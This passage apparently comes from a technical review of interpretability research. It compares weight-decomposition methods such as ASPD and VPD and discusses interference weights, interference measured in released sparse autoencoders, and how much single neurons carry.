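*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called ASPD. A sparse autoencoder learns features from the model's activations, and each feature also switches one subcomponent of a weight matrix on or off. ASPD trains the active subcomponents to reproduce that matrix's output, whereas VPD measures the effect on the model's final output, which may be many layers away. Cao and colleagues treat a transcoder as a special case in which the direction that detects a feature is also the direction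 the subcomponent reads.

They decomposed one matrix in each of three models. The table gives intruder-test scores, for which chance is 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with the local training signal | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD performs at or close to chance on the two larger models, even when weakly important subcomponents are ignored. This is a serious problem for the claim that VPD can scale, but Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, with a different set-up from that of VPD's developers. They decomposed single matrices with 32 active subcomponents on average, whereas the original VPD run covered 24 matrices with about nine active in each.

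ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements. Its subcomponents don't have to add up to the trained weights, and the output doesn't have to stay the same when arbitrary combinations of subcomponents are removed. Cao and colleagues dropped these requirements after finding that they had mixed or negative effects on the scores. But an intruder test cannot detect the errors these requirements are meant to prevent, such as a lookup table made of coherent entries.

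An editing experiment gives better evidence that the ASPD subcomponents matter to the model. Cao and colleagues chose target features from a separately trained autoencoder, removed the subcomponents that affected them most, and measured the ratio of the change in the targets to the change in other features. For single targets in Qwen-3-8B, the ratio for ASPD was 6.7 times the ratio for randomly chosen subcomponents, while for VPD it was 0.9 times. The ASPD ratio was still only 0.053, so the edits were far from confined to their targets.

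### Real connections and interference weights

Once features have been learned at two places in a model, multiplying out the weights between them gives the connection from each feature at the first place to each feature at the second. Olah and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it exists only because features share dimensions. Their simplest toy model has 100 features and 10,000 connections, but its task ideally needs only 100 connections, one from each feature to its own output.

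Training the same toy model twice from different random starts helps distinguish real connections from interference weights. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a small language model, which suggests that the language model contains interference weights too.

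Removing each connection in turn and measuring the loss works in toy models but takes too much computation in large ones. With ten million features on each side, there would be 10¹⁴ connections to test. Olah and colleagues therefore tried scores that are faster to compute, based on a connection's size, its average effect, how often it has an effect, and whether it affects large outputs. These scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the loss benefit they captured than by how many real connections they found. Loss benefit is probably the more useful measure, since missing a trivial connection has little effect on the loss.

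Correlations between features complicate this further. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The connections between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. These large negative connections do no harm, because when a feature in one set is present, those in the other are absent, and the ReLU sets their negative outputs to zero. A weight between two features may therefore be large only because nothing in the training data pushed it to be smaller.

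Some overlap may also be useful. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, in which unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, in which the overlap reflects a relationship between the features. For example, the days of the week may share a subspace because the model uses their cyclic order. If so, removing every overlap between features would delete information along with the noise.

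Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence. They are also unsure whether researchers can safely ignore interference weights. These weights affect the network's behaviour, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that make a network fail.

### Interference in released models

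Researchers can use the directions in a sparse autoencoder's decoder to compare learned features with the interference floor. Borobia and colleagues did this for 40 released matrices. In their abstract, they list 24 autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP output matrices, but in their introduction they describe all 40 as autoencoders. The distinction matters because each direction in an MLP output matrix belongs to a neuron, not a learned feature.

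| Directions | Least possible interference, relative to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random, with the same shape | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| Released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

The second row controls for the effect of training the autoencoder itself. Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders with the same recipe on a trained model and on a copy with random weights. The ranges in the table overlap slightly, but interference in the autoencoders for the random copy was close to the floor in all ten pairs of layers. The excess interference in the released matrices therefore depends on what the model has learned.

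We would expect an excess of 20% if half the features had about 1.4 times the average leverage and the other half about 0.6 times. This unevenness isn't necessarily a flaw, since the best arrangement gives more leverage to features that occur more often. But the autoencoder may also have produced it by learning several copies of some directions, which would then share their leverage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists duplicated features among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. The control, a randomly initialised model, has no learned structure to duplicate, so it cannot exclude this explanation.

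Borobia and colleagues also calculated the number of active features at which linear detection can fail, as they had for their small networks. All 40 matrices reached this limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random code of the same shape. The limit depends on the worst feature and the worst combination of feature strengths, which may never occur in real text.

### How much single neurons carry

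A few neurons can dominate a decision, as in the true-or-false tests by Ahmad and colleagues. But a neuron that dominates one task may serve many unrelated features on other inputs, so this result is weak evidence about whether the neuron is monosemantic. Other behaviours are much more widely distributed. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study in which changing how Gemma-2-2B refuses requests required removing 2,538 autoencoder features, and backup features became active when others were suppressed.

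VPD could help measure neuron sharing, because several subcomponents can write to the same MLP neuron. The neuron applies its nonlinear function to their sum, which makes it hard to divide the activation among features, as in the toy model. In preliminary measurements, Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents may interact more simply at neurons than in the worst case, but they consider this far from definitive.

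Another option is to train language models with few nonzero weights, since a neuron with few connections is less able to combine unrelated features. Barez and colleagues describe this as making models interpretable by design, and Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues that reports interpretable circuits in such models. Sparse weights can make a network less accurate, as Jermyn and colleagues found when they deleted random connections before training. A useful comparison would therefore match a sparse and a dense model on loss, then measure how much of each layer's output comes through neurons that respond to a single learned feature.
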